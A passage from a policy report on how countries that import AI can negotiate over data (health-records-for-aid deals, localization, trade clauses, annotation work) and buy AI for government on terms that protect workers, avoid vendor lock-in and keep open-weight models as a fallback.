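Enforcement is the weak point, because the owner of a dataset rarely finds out which models trained on it. The community can keep part of the collection unpublished and release it only under a signed contract. India's data-sharing framework, described in Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026), builds on a design in which developers bring their model to a secure computing environment and never receive a copy of the data. The owner can then cut off access but can't remove what the model has already learned.

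### Health records in exchange for aid

Some of the largest recent deals over national data are aid agreements. You, Gao and Xu (2026), in *U.S. health aid meets resistance across Africa*, an article for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, report that the United States has signed health agreements worth $20 billion with more than 30 countries since December 2025. The money is for programs against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, and several governments have objected to the data terms:

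- Ghana refused in April 2026. The offer was for five years of aid in return for 25 years of health records, and the head of Ghana's data protection agency said ten American entities could have used the data without prior approval.
- Zimbabwe left the talks in February. Its spokesperson said the country would have shared data and biological samples with no guarantee of access to the resulting vaccines or treatments.
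- Zambia shelved its agreement in May after the US government asked it to sign a deal on critical minerals at the same time.

Kenya signed a health deal in which the United States pledged about $1.6 billion over five years and Kenya was to add $850 million. Together these make up the total in ABC News' *A Kenyan court nullifies a $2.5bn 'America First' health deal* (2026). The American share comes to about $6 per Kenyan per year. It pays for treatment as well as data, so the price of the data alone is unknown.

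The High Court suspended the deal within weeks. The Court of Appeal then let it go ahead while the case continued, because stopping it could have cut off patients' treatment (allAfrica's *Court of Appeal Clears Kenya-U.S. Health Deal for Implementation Pending Appeal* (2026)). On December 8, 2026, the High Court struck the agreement down for breaching the constitution (Xinhua's *Kenyan court nullifies U.S. health funding deal* (2026)). The petitioners had complained that the public was excluded from the decision. One of them, a consumer group, also argued that no Kenyan court or regulator could recall data once it had gone abroad. The ruling can't bring back any records that left while the appeal order was in force.

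Tying data to medicine weakens a government's position, because refusing the data terms puts patients at risk. The US health talks followed the elimination of the American aid agency USAID, according to a press release on allAfrica, *Human Rights Assessment of the 2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements* (2026). A health ministry should negotiate data separately from treatment if it can. It could also ask for terms that help its workers, such as jobs for local analysts and cheap access to any diagnostic tool built with the data. The eye-photograph tool that rejected a fifth of nurses' pictures might have worked much better with training images from their clinics.

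### Keeping data in the country

Localization rules require companies to store certain data on servers inside the country. India's central bank has required this for payment data since 2018, and in 2021 it barred Mastercard from adding new Indian customers for about a year because the company had not complied. Countries with less attractive markets than India's can expect some companies to leave rather than comply.

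Localization creates few permanent jobs, because a data center needs many builders but few staff once it is running. Suppose the example country required providers to process all business data locally, and the providers raised prices by 10%, as OpenAI already does for regional processing. On $1 billion of annual purchases, local firms would pay an extra $100 million. If ten data centers employed 100 people each, the extra cost would be $100,000 a year per job, nearly 17 times the $6,000 wage in the earlier examples. Users might also get new models later, as OpenAI's customers in the United Arab Emirates did. Localization makes more sense for a narrow class of data, such as military or health records, where security justifies the cost.

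Restrictions on data flows also reduce trade. Sun and Trefler (2023), in *The Impact of AI and Cross-Border Data Regulation on International Trade*, matched 35,575 popular mobile apps with their developers' AI patents, using 2015–2020 data. AI raised an app's foreign users more than tenfold on average, but the effect was half as large in countries with strong restrictions. People in those countries used foreign AI less, and developers abroad lost customers. The study does not measure how a country's restrictions affect its own exports, and it predates chatbots.

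Data localization is a clear danger to countries that export services, even without a measurement of the harm. A call center in Cebu can work only if American customers' records can move between the two countries. Philippine privacy law therefore exempts data that companies lawfully collected from foreigners abroad and process in the Philippines, and India's 2023 law has a similar exemption. Any services exporter that adopts localization should include the same kind of exemption.

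### Data clauses in trade agreements

Many countries have already given up some of these choices in trade agreements. The trans-Pacific agreement known as the CPTPP, whose members include Vietnam, Malaysia and Mexico, stops governments from blocking business data transfers or requiring local servers unless they have a legitimate public policy reason. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada has no such exception for servers. Both agreements stop governments from demanding a program's source code as a condition of sale. That makes it harder to inspect software that ranks job applicants, for example, although the North American agreement lets regulators ask for the code in a specific investigation.

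Both agreements exclude information held by or for a government. Mexico can therefore decide who can access its public hospitals' records, even though it can't make an American provider keep private firms' data in Mexico. This exclusion protects the data that is most useful in a negotiation, so a trade ministry should insist on it in every new agreement.

Recent American agreements add other limits. In its 2025 agreement, Malaysia promised to allow data transfers to the United States and not to demand source code or other technology from American companies as a condition of doing business. It also promised not to make American cloud and social media companies pay into a domestic fund, which a compulsory royalty pool might come close to breaching. Countries can also face pressure without a treaty. Leitão reports that twenty Republican members of Congress asked the White House to put Brazil's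 separate digital competition bill at the top of its trade talks.

### Comparing the instruments

| Instrument | Income | Local jobs | Tools for local workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training royalties | About $0.40 per worker in the example | Some support for writers and journalists | No direct effect |
| Open datasets | None | A little collection work | Better, especially in local languages |
| Community licenses | Small and hard to enforce | A little collection work | Better, if local use is free |
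| Localization | Negative for most firms | About 1,000 in the example | Costlier, and sometimes later |
| Health data for aid | Large, but it pays for clinics | Mostly in health care | Better only if the contract requires it |

Local-language datasets are the best option for most importing countries. They are cheap, don't violate trade agreements, and help workers who can't use an English-language model well.

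### Annotation work

Annotation, which includes labeling images, transcribing speech and grading models' answers, is the part of the data business that employs many people. India's software trade association, Nasscom, estimated that about 70,000 Indians did such work in 2020, bringing in $250 million, and forecast up to a million workers by 2030. The 2020 revenue comes to about $3,600 per worker, and wages were lower than that.

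Time magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers who labeled violent and abusive text for OpenAI took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI paid their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, $12.50 an hour, so the workers got 11–16% of what OpenAI paid. The rest had to cover offices, managers and profit. Some workers said the material left them with lasting distress.

Even at $2 an hour, 20,000 full-time annotators would earn $80 million a year, four times the royalty income in the example. But the jobs can disappear quickly. Sama ended its work for OpenAI eight months early, and in 2024 Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI, stopped offering work in Kenya with little warning. AI models can now do much of the simple labeling, and providers increasingly want doctors, lawyers and programmers to judge harder answers. Nasscom's forecast predates ChatGPT, so it is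 a poor basis for a ten-year plan.

A labor ministry should plan for basic annotation jobs that may last only two or three years. It can count annotators separately from other outsourcing staff, enforce minimum wages and limits on exposure to disturbing material, and avoid paying for long courses in labeling. Kenya has the most reason to do this soon because it is relying on a million outsourcing jobs.

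### How data deals go wrong

Exclusive data contracts fetch a higher price, but they let the provider shut out everyone else, including the country's own universities and startups. If a provider insists on exclusivity, the government can offer it a one-year head start and keep free access for local researchers throughout.

Some governments and hospitals hand over data before agreeing on the terms. In Britain, a London hospital group gave Google's DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients to test a kidney-injury app, and in 2017 the privacy regulator found that the hospital group had broken data protection law. A government loses its bargaining power once it has delivered all the data, so it should first publish the terms and get whatever approval its constitution requires, then release the data in batches as the other side pays or delivers what it promised. Data terms in ordinary government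 contracts, covered in the next section, need the same care.

Data localization fails when nobody in the country can use the data. A health ministry may, for example, keep every scan on a server in the capital and reject every local hospital that asks to train a model on them. A simple check is to count the local teams that used the data in the past year. For royalties, the equivalent check is the share of the money collected that reached creators within a year. If patients start avoiding clinics or refusing to give their names because they think the state is selling their records, the ministry should suspend the data deal, because leaving diseases such as tuberculosis untreated would do more harm than losing the royalties.

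## Buying AI for government on terms that help workers

Governments also buy AI for their own offices, and as customers they can set conditions. The World Bank puts the public sector at 15–30% of formal employment in many emerging and developing economies. Much of that work is data entry, record keeping and drafting, which AI does well. A ministry that buys a model for these offices therefore decides what happens to its own clerks and how much work local technology firms get.

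### Start with a slow task

The World Bank advises agencies to choose a problem before they choose a tool, because adding AI to a badly designed process only makes a bad process faster. The problem was clear at Brazil's Supreme Federal Court, where clerks took 40 minutes to check whether an appeal raised an issue important beyond the case itself. An AI tool now does this check in five seconds.

A court that received 30,000 such appeals a year would save 20,000 hours, the work of about 11 clerks, minus the time people spend checking the results. The ministry should work out this number before it invites bids, and write down what those clerks will do instead. They can clear the court's backlog if it has one, but otherwise they need other posts. The World Bank gives the example of a tax officer who moves from data entry to audit analysis, which works only if the tax office retrains the officer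 and rewrites the job description.

### Check who will run it

The World Bank also applies its steps of adopting and adapting to individual agencies. Agencies that still keep some records on paper should start with ready-made tools, and those with working digital systems can adapt a model to their own documents. Every buyer needs a few people who can judge a seller's claims, test the output and understand how the model, the data and the surrounding software fit together.

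Government staff may already be using AI. In a survey of 560 judicial workers in 96 countries, 44% had used AI tools at work but only 9% had received any guidance. In a World Bank survey, no low-income countries and only a third of lower-middle-income ones had enterprise AI licenses for civil servants. A ministry can ask its staff what they use free chatbots for and promise not to punish them for their answers. It will learn what the tools it buys need to do and which confidential files staff are already putting into chatbots.

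Governments need to budget for AI beyond its launch. They usually pay for software as a project, with a large contract up front and little for maintenance, so the system decays until they replace it at a higher price. This works badly for AI because most of its cost comes after launch, in usage fees, testing and changes of model. The World Bank recommends a small permanent team with its own budget, and contracts small enough that the government can switch sellers. It cites practitioners who believe, as a rule of thumb rather than a measured result, that most government technology could provide 85% of the functions for 10% of the usual cost if agencies started small. A permanent team also creates public jobs, and clerks who know the old process are good candidates for them.

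### Test on local cases

The World Bank asked four frontier models about 20 public services in 166 countries. Most countries scored between 6 and 10, and countries where English is the main official language scored 0.2 to 0.4 points higher than others with similar incomes. A small average gap can hide serious errors in one language or service, so each agency needs its own test.

The agency can draw a random sample of finished cases in every language it works in and have both the model and its own staff handle them. Someone with no ties to the seller then grades the results without knowing which are which. If the model gets 10% wrong in a sample of 400, its true error rate is probably between 7% and 13%. With 50 cases, it could be from 2% to 18%. The model's error rate is most useful when compared with the staff's. A local university can run the test, which also creates some work for speakers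 of smaller languages.

Japan opened a government AI platform to about 100,000 officials in May 2026 and aims for 180,000. The Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* (2026) describes a blind test planned for September to November, in which officials would see answers from different models in random order and pick the better one. The results are meant to guide the next year's purchases. eWeek's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova* (2026) names the foreign competitors. Officials may prefer a fluent answer that is wrong, so graded test cases are still necessary.

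### What governments got for their money

Britain has published some of the more careful evaluations. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) covers 3,549 office staff who had Microsoft's assistant for six months. They reported saving 19 minutes a day compared with similar colleagues who didn't have it, but nobody timed the work. The department gave out licenses first come, first served, so keen users were probably overrepresented. An earlier trial across the British government put the saving at 26 minutes a day. The World Bank calls that trial randomized, but the department notes that the trial relied on what users reported and had no formal comparison group.

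*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025), which studied 1,000 licenses, found no evidence that the time saved with the assistant had raised productivity. Users' colleagues hadn't noticed any improvement, and some tasks, such as scheduling meetings, took longer. A finance ministry might still be tempted to cut posts, since a saving of 19 minutes a day for 3,549 people equals, on paper, about 150 full-time posts.

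An AI license that pays for itself in London may not do so in Accra, where wages are lower. Saving 19 minutes a day over 220 working days adds up to about 70 hours. At the $6,000 wage used in earlier examples, or about $3 an hour, that time is worth $210. A license at $15 a month, OpenAI's standard fee for government users, costs $180 a year before usage charges. If staff turn only half of the saved time into useful work, the agency loses money. Agencies that pay low wages should buy licenses only for the few tasks where AI saves hours, rather than for all staff.

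In February 2025, Malaysia gave more than 400,000 civil servants Google's Gemini tools after a pilot with 270 officers, according to SoyaCincau (2025). The digital ministry and Google said that 97% of the officers saved "up to" 3.25 hours a week, which doesn't show how much they typically saved. CRN Asia's *Google Cloud empowers nearly half a million civil servants in Malaysia* reports that the government paid nothing extra for the program. It came through Awantec, a local partner that already had a RM294 million (about $62 million) contract to supply Google services to the government until late 2028.

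Malaysia's public universities are paying RM16.4 million (about $4 million) for 13 months of Google's AI tools for students, lecturers and administrators, according to The Star's *Awantec wins Education Ministry deals* (2025). The article lists aims such as better teaching, but gives no number of users and no target for judging the purchase. The tools extend Google software that the universities already had, which makes it hard for rivals to compete at renewal.

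### Clauses that protect workers

| Clause | What to ask for | What it secures |
|---|---|---|
| Staff consultation | Staff representatives see the test results and have 60 days to respond before launch | A say while the plan can still change |
| Redeployment | Every affected worker gets an offer of another post, including workers employed by contractors | Income for people whose tasks disappear |
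| Training hours | 20 paid hours per user, in the local language, before launch | Staff who can catch the model's mistakes |
| Local integrators | At least half of installation and support hours worked in the country | Wages and skills that stay |
| Data return | All inputs, outputs, logs and settings in an open format within 30 days of a request | The freedom to leave without losing records |
| Right to switch | No exclusivity, and connections that work with other models | Competition after signing |
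| Renewal price | Increases no higher than inflation for two renewals | A budget that doesn't squeeze staff costs |
| Model withdrawal | Six months' notice, with the old and new models running side by side | Time to retest and retrain |
| Independent testing | Tests in every working language before launch and after each change of model | Protection for citizens, and for staff who would get the blame |

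A foreign provider can't promise that a ministry will find its clerks new posts. The consultation and redeployment terms therefore belong in an agreement between the ministry and the union, and the finance ministry can refuse to release the money until both have signed. Contractors' employees need separate terms. If a tax office has outsourced its data entry, automating that work could eliminate 80 jobs without affecting any public employees. The World Bank recommends that government contracts require contractors to help their displaced workers move to other positions.

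Other governments have drafted wording for some of the remaining clauses. The *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, drafted for US federal contracts by the government's purchasing agency, GSA, would treat logs and other data that the AI system produces as government data. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the draft would give agencies 30 days to compare a major new version with the old one before the old one is withdrawn, and 15 days for a minor version. Those periods are too short for an office that has to retest in five languages.

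Even the US government had to give ground on its proposed AI contract clause. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes a revised version that limits what sellers owe when an agency shuts a system down and gives them a chance to fix problems before the agency can cancel for cause. A small country will get less, and the Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic demands can stall or end a negotiation. Data return and notice of withdrawal are the terms most worth insisting on, because providers can easily grant them and the agency can't arrange them afterward. If a provider won't change its standard terms, a local reseller can take on some of the obligations, for example by promising to supply an equivalent model if the original is withdrawn.

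The EU and Australia publish model clauses for buying AI that any government can copy. Sanchez-Graells complains in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the European set gives buyers little help with fitting the clauses into a full contract. The European clauses follow the EU's AI Act, and the Australian ones follow privacy, security and intellectual property law, so a labor ministry will have to write the terms on jobs itself.

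### A cheap license that is expensive to leave

American agencies have just renewed AI deals that for a year gave them ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude for $1 or less per agency. About 3.4 million staff had access. In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman argues that the government lost its leverage by taking the discounts, because undoing months of habits and connections is so disruptive. OpenAI's new offer was fairly generous, with half-price usage for 27 months from October 2026 and no minimum spending (GSA, 2026). But agencies now pay for what they use, and few importing countries are as attractive a customer as the US government.

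A provider that knows a customer would find it costly to leave can charge up to

highest renewal price = rival's price + (switching cost ÷ years left)

An agency with 10,000 users might need a tool for four years. Offer A costs $2 per user per month in the first year, with no limit on later prices. Offer B costs $10 and includes data return and open connections. To leave A, the agency would have to rebuild 20 connections at $50,000 each, retrain staff for eight hours each at $3 an hour, convert its old records for $260,000 and run both systems for three months for $300,000. Leaving A would cost $1.8 million in total, compared with $300,000 for B.

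| | Offer A | Offer B |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $240,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Years 2–4 if rivals charge $10 | $5,400,000 | $3,600,000 |
| **Total** | **$5,640,000** | **$4,800,000** |
| Years 2–4 if rivals charge $6 | $3,960,000 | $2,460,000 |
| **Total** | **$4,200,000** | **$3,660,000** |

B is cheaper either way, even if the agency has to pay to leave it when rivals cut their prices. The example assumes that provider A charges as much as it can, but a provider that wants other government customers may charge less. If rivals stay at $10, A is the better deal if leaving it costs less than $960,000. The agency should ask for A's price with B's exit terms before it chooses.

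An agency may need to leave an AI vendor for reasons other than price. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), the US government ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company's dispute with the Department of Defense. An agency that can switch vendors in a month can keep working under such an order, whichever government issues it.

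### When to favor local firms

A local-content rule reserves part of a contract for domestic suppliers or lets them win with a higher price. Suppose a foreign firm offers to install and run a system for $1 million a year and would spend $200,000 of that in the country. A local firm asks for $1.15 million and would spend $805,000 there. Choosing the local firm costs taxpayers $150,000 more a year and pays for $605,000 more local work. But that work is a gain only if the people who do it would otherwise have been idle or in worse jobs. The country comes out ahead if that is true of at least about a quarter of the extra work (150 ÷ 605). That share is plausible if the work goes to laid-off support technicians, but unlikely if it goes to senior engineers, who are in high demand.

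A local-content rule for government AI contracts can build an industry over several years if several local firms compete, the government buys regularly and the skills also sell abroad. It raises prices without building an industry if one firm wins every time, or if "local" just means locally registered. A reseller can meet that definition while passing most of the money to the foreign AI provider, so the rule should count hours worked in the country.

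The rule should apply to installation and support, not to the model. One version of the draft US clause prohibited AI components made or controlled by non-US entities, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*. An importing country that copied it would rule out most frontier models.

International agreements limit these rules. Nearly 50 members of the World Trade Organization, including the EU countries, Japan and Singapore, belong to its Agreement on Government Procurement. For purchases the agreement covers, they must treat one another's suppliers like their own and can't demand local content. Most developing countries, including India, haven't joined, and the WTO's general rules exempt what governments buy for their own use. But the CPTPP has similar limits, with transition periods for some members, so a ministry should check its country's regional trade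 agreements too.

Governments can often help local firms without mentioning nationality. France favored open-source software in its public purchases, and the World Bank reports that this increased the number of software startups and employment in the digital sector. Rwanda lets agencies publish a problem instead of a technical specification. Firms compete in stages and keep the rights to what they build, which gives startups a chance against large foreign sellers. A requirement for on-site support in Kinyarwanda within two hours also favors Rwandans, and it is easy to justify if the office needs that support.

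### Unused licenses and lone bidders

Login records usually show the first sign of a bad purchase. If an agency pays $10 a month for each license and only 30% of the holders use it, the agency pays about $33 a month per active user. The Spanish bank BBVA gave its first licenses to its most motivated staff, on the condition that they would lose them if they didn't use them, and went from 3,000 to 11,000 users in about a year. An agency can take back any license that nobody has used for two months. It should also ask why the license went unused, because staff may have gone back to a free chatbot that works better.

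Many government AI pilots are never evaluated. In the World Bank's survey, 80% of low- and lower-middle-income countries had either no way or only a basic way to evaluate their AI systems. Late evaluations are not much better. Britain's business department tested Redbox, an AI tool developed inside the government, until March 2025 but did not publish its evaluation until September 2026. By then the central government unit behind the original Redbox had closed that version, though the department had kept its own. A ministry can set the evaluation date before the pilot starts and hold back the last 20% of the payment until the results are public.

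A renewal with only one bidder means rivals think they can't win. The tender may name features that only the current product has, or leave too little time to move the data. Agencies should start the renewal process a year before the contract ends, and could keep a tenth of their users on a second provider's model so they have a working alternative when negotiations begin.

Workers may lose out even when the software works well. The agency should count how many of the workers promised another post still have one a year later, and what they are paid. Contractors should report the same figures, because their staff are the easiest to drop without the ministry noticing.

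## Bargaining with foreign AI providers

An agency buying software for its clerks can bargain only with its own budget, but a government negotiating for the whole country can also offer things such as millions of new users or a site for a data center. How much the government gets in return depends on each side's outside option, which is what that side can fall back on if there is no deal.

### The range of possible deals

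A buyer won't pay more than its next best option would cost, and a provider won't accept less than it could earn without the deal. Any price between those limits leaves both better off. Negotiating skill and patience affect where the price falls in that range, but a better alternative for either side changes that side's limit.

If talks over a national deal fail, people and firms can still subscribe at the public price. Suppose a provider charges $20 a month and spends $5 serving each user. A government wants subscriptions for a million people, a tenth of whom already pay for their own. The provider would lose its profit on those customers, so the lowest price it could accept is

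cost per user + share who already pay × (public price − cost per user) = $5 + 0.10 × $15 = $6.50

That would cost the government $78 million a year. If half of the million already subscribed, the minimum would be $12.50. Countries where few people pay for AI can therefore ask for the largest discounts. A ministry won't know the provider's costs, but it can estimate roughly how low the price can go by getting quotes from two or three rivals.

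### What a country can offer

Most importing countries are small customers. Even in the worst case, firms in the example country with 50 million workers would pay providers about $1 billion a year, which is 1% of the market if providers earn $100 billion worldwide. But new users can be worth more to providers than the revenue they bring in now, because people and firms that have built habits around one assistant find it hard to switch.

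Providers also want electricity and land, which governments have been selling cheaply. Uzbekistan offers data centers tax exemptions and discounted power, and India has promised foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047. The World Bank warns that countries may keep undercutting one another. A 100-megawatt data center running at 90% of capacity uses about 790 million kilowatt-hours a year, so a discount of one cent per kilowatt-hour costs $7.9 million annually. If the center employs 100 people, that comes to $79,000 per job each year. A government would do better to trade the discount for a share of the center's computing capacity, which local firms could use to run open-weight models.

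A company can choose another country before it builds a data center, but afterward it can't move the buildings or the power lines, so the government can demand more. Economists call this the obsolescing bargain. Companies anticipate it and may ask for higher returns or make shorter commitments. A government can reassure them by writing review dates into the contract, for example by ending a power discount after five years unless the company has met its targets. The government's advantage after construction is probably smaller than with a mine, because chips make up much of a data center's cost and the company can decline to replace them.

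Governments can offer AI providers regulatory certainty without giving up much. According to the World Bank, companies routinely invest in heavily regulated places and mainly fear sudden changes. A government can promise notice and consultation before changing a rule and still hold every company to its labor law. Public endorsement is also easy to give, and it is worth most to a provider when the country is the first of its kind to sign. Mineral deposits bring less leverage than governments hope, since most developing countries lack the plants to process what they mine.

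### What to ask for

| Request | Why a provider might agree | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower price | Each extra user costs little | Compare with what other governments pay |
| Continued access | Existing customers are cheap to keep | Notice period and penalties in the contract |
| Better local-language quality | The improvement also sells in neighboring countries | Independent tests after each new release |
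| Usage figures by occupation | The company already counts use by country | Quarterly totals that use the official job classification |
| Notice of major automation products | A confidential briefing gives little away | Whether the labor ministry heard before the launch |
| Money for training | Trained workers use more AI | How many people finish, and how many use it at work |

Usage figures are the easiest of these to get. OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) compares more than 70 countries and finds that some use three times as much advanced reasoning per person as others. A labor ministry would need the same data by occupation, with small groups left out to protect privacy.

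Advance notice of new products is the hardest term to negotiate, because providers guard their launch plans. A government could realistically ask for a confidential briefing a few weeks before the release of any product aimed at an industry that employs at least, say, 50,000 people in the country. For the Philippines, that would include a voice agent built for call centers.

### What governments have signed

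Malta has one of the better-documented deals. In May 2026 it offered everyone aged 14 or over a free year of ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft's Copilot for completing an online course of about two hours, available in Maltese and English (Government of Malta, *Malta first in the world*, 2026). Having two suppliers gave people a choice and let Malta compare them. BusinessNow.mt's *15,839 complete 'AI for Everyone' programme since its launch* reports that more than 29,000 people started in the first seven weeks. About 3% of the population finished and received a subscription. At $20 a month, those subscriptions would be worth up to $3.8 million for the year. Neither the government's announcement nor OpenAI's (2026) gives the price Malta paid, so other countries can't use it as a benchmark. The completion figures also don't show whether the course helped anyone at work.

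Malta did publish the price of an earlier purchase. The Office of the Prime Minister of Malta's *Prime Minister Robert Abela announces an AI investment in collaboration with Microsoft* (2025) puts Copilot and training for 8,000 public employees at €4 million over two years, or about €21 per person per month. American governments now get better terms on a different product. In *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, OpenAI extends its federal offer to state, local and tribal governments, with no license fee and half-price usage. Constantin's *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California* (2026) reports that California signed on similar terms in December 2026, months after a comparable deal for Claude. An importing government can quote those terms when it negotiates, although providers have political reasons to offer better terms at home.

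Chile's agreement is much vaguer. In November 2026 it signed a memorandum with OpenAI on using AI in public administration, training civil servants and helping startups. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the memorandum is non-binding and sets no investment, with the details to come later. Chile has therefore given OpenAI publicity, one of the few things it could offer for free, before settling what it will get in return. It can still ask for usage figures or language tests before it signs anything binding. OpenAI also works with the school systems of Estonia and Greece, and Anthropic has run a pilot for teachers in Iceland.

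In India, AI companies offered free subscriptions directly to the public. OpenAI made its low-cost ChatGPT Go plan free for a year from November 2025. Google offered 500 million customers of the phone company Jio an 18-month Gemini subscription worth $400, and Perplexity, an AI search company, offered Airtel customers a one-year plan worth 17,000 rupees (about $200). Khaleej Times' *With freebies, OpenAI, Google vie for Indian users and training data* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's daily users in India rose sevenfold in a year to 73 million, more than twice the American number. Analysts quoted in the article thought the companies also wanted to train on conversations in India's many languages.

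The offers reduced the companies' sales at first. In-app purchases fell 22% in November and 18% in December 2025, according to The Hans India's *India Emerges as Global Leader in AI App Downloads*. But if one in ten of those 73 million people later paid the old price of $54 a year, OpenAI would earn about $390 million a year. OpenAI has also brought advertising to the free and Go plans in India, according to IANS's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (2026).

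The free year of ChatGPT Go is now ending, and the plan renews at 399 rupees a month unless the user cancels, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026). Some users who cancel, complain about the price and name Gemini as their alternative are reportedly offered 99 rupees a month for three months (Kanchwala, *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99*, 2026). OpenAI hasn't explained who qualifies. If the reports are right, having a rival to switch to can temporarily cut the price by three-quarters. These were commercial promotions, so no ministry used them to ask for language tests, usage figures or limits on training with Indians' conversations.

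### How a fallback changes the price

The same thing can happen on a much larger scale when a firm buys AI to replace staff. Levy Yeyati derives the pricing rule from earlier sections by assuming that a supplier and a buyer split the saving over the buyer's fallback, which is to have people do the work. Take the firm that replaces $500,000 of work, and suppose the service costs the provider $50,000 to supply. A provider with few rivals that takes 80% of the saving charges

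0.80 × $500,000 + 0.20 × $50,000 = $410,000

Now suppose the firm could run an open-weight model for $180,000 a year, made up of $40,000 for computing, $90,000 for engineers and $50,000 for extra checking. The provider can then charge at most $180,000, the price that matches this fallback. If the two sides split the remaining saving as before, the price is $154,000.

| | People are the only fallback | Open-weight fallback | No open model, and local skills have faded |
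|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the fallback | $500,000 | $180,000 | $700,000 |
| Provider's price | $410,000 | $154,000–$180,000 | $570,000 |
| Firm's saving, compared with doing the work by hand today | $90,000 | $320,000–$346,000 | −$70,000 |

The firm gains at least $230,000 a year without using the open-weight model. If it keeps the gain as profit, the government collects another $57,500 in tax, nearly three times what a 10% withholding tax would raise from the $200,000 contract in the earlier example.

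The last column illustrates Levy Yeyati's argument about renewals. Once a firm has let its bookkeepers go, hiring and training new ones may cost $700,000, and the provider can raise its price above what the work used to cost. When many firms do this, experienced bookkeepers become scarcer, so each firm's decision weakens the others' bargaining position. Firms have no reason to consider this effect, which is an argument for the government to keep some training in these skills going.

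As with the withholding tax, the formula fits negotiated contracts best, such as one for an agent that handles a whole claims department.

### Open-weight models as the fallback

The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. This gap may not matter much to a firm that was satisfied with last year's closed models. It matters more for long tasks that an agent must complete alone, where small errors accumulate. Mistral in France and several American companies also publish open-weight models, which helps governments that don't want to depend on Chinese ones.

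An analyst can compare models by their cost per correct result. Suppose the closed model costs $440 to read 10,000 invoices and gets 2% wrong, while an open-weight model costs $60 and gets 4% wrong. The open model saves $380 but makes 200 more mistakes, so it is cheaper as long as a mistake costs less than $1.90 to fix. If a clerk earning $3 an hour takes ten minutes to fix a mistake, each fix costs 50 cents. A mistake that leads to a wrong payment could cost far more.

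Small firms rarely have enough work to justify running a model themselves. If a suitable machine rents for $20 an hour, leaving it on all year costs about $175,000. A firm that reads 10,000 invoices a month pays about $5,300 a year for GPT-6.2 Astra, so 34 such firms would have to share the machine before the rent alone cost each of them less than Astra. Hosting companies spread the cost across many customers by selling the use of open-weight models by the token. Since any host can offer the same model, competition keeps their prices close to cost.

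In case open releases continue to decline, a government can store copies of the strongest current open models, with their licenses, and pay a university to test them regularly. The copies would keep working but would fall further behind newer models each month.

The World Bank points out that running open-weight models at scale requires either a domestic data center with foreign-controlled chips or a cloud company based in one of the major powers. Still, a chip in a local data center is harder to take away than an online service.

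### When access stops

The loss of Anthropic's best models for two and a half weeks in June showed that a provider's own government can cut off the provider's customers. No contract would have prevented this, because a provider can promise six months' notice before it withdraws a product for business reasons, but it can't promise to disobey an order from Washington or Beijing. An importing government should therefore ask providers for refunds and help moving to another model, and raise the risk of government-ordered cutoffs with the provider's government.

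Importing chips carries the same risk. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since 2018. In January 2025 it published a rule that would have capped the number most countries could buy, exempting 18 allies but not India, Poland or Switzerland. The next administration withdrew the rule in May, days before companies had to comply, so a country planning a data center that spring would have had to change its plans twice.

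A provider can also cut off a customer because of rules made abroad. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored them within days, after Nayara went to court.

Some governments seek safety by joining a coalition led by the supplier's government. India, the Philippines and Singapore, for example, have joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains. The World Bank finds that members tend to rely on the United States for trade and defense, while the United States relies much less on them. Membership may help with investment, but the June order covered every foreign national, including citizens of member countries.

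A firm can decide how much protection to buy by estimating what an outage would cost. If a firm has automated $500,000 of work a year, an outage of 13 working days would leave about $26,000 of that work undone. One such outage every five years would cost an average of $5,200 a year, too little to justify a standby system for invoices. Hospitals and payment systems should have standby systems, because delays there harm people.

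### Should a country build its own model?

Supporters of a national model argue that nobody abroad can switch it off, that it can serve local languages and hold secret data, and that the engineers who build it stay useful. They also expect it to improve the country's bargaining position with foreign providers.

A national model strengthens firms' bargaining position only if it is a better fallback than what they already have. If an open-weight model costs a firm $180,000 a year and the national model costs $220,000 because it needs more checking, foreign providers can ignore the national one. If adapting the open-weight model to local invoices and tax forms cuts its cost to $150,000, each contract would cost up to $30,000 less. Across the example country, the savings would be about $4.8 million a year in the low case for automation and $156 million in the high case. A $3 million adaptation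 project would pay for itself within a year in either case, but a $150 million national model would do so only in the high case.

The World Bank objects to broader efforts at "AI sovereignty" because a country with its own data center still depends on foreign hardware and software. It adds that separate national systems lose economies of scale, and that small countries lose the most. A government that has staked its reputation on building at home also can't abandon the project when residents object, as residents have done over data centers in Malaysia, Brazil and Mexico. The World Bank recommends a middle path in which countries use several suppliers, adopt open models and form coalitions with like-minded countries.

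The best argument for a national effort to train AI models is that developers may stop releasing good open-weight ones. A small team that adapts open models every year and knows how to train one provides much of the same protection at a fraction of the cost. Large markets such as India, Brazil and Japan have a stronger case for going further because they can spread the cost over more users.

### Bargaining together

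A provider can leave one small market more easily than it can leave twenty. When a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta in 2025, the company said it might leave the country. The World Bank describes two regional declarations on AI, one by 17 Latin American and Caribbean countries in 2024 and one by 49 African countries in 2025. Both mostly state strategy, and neither commits the countries to negotiate together.

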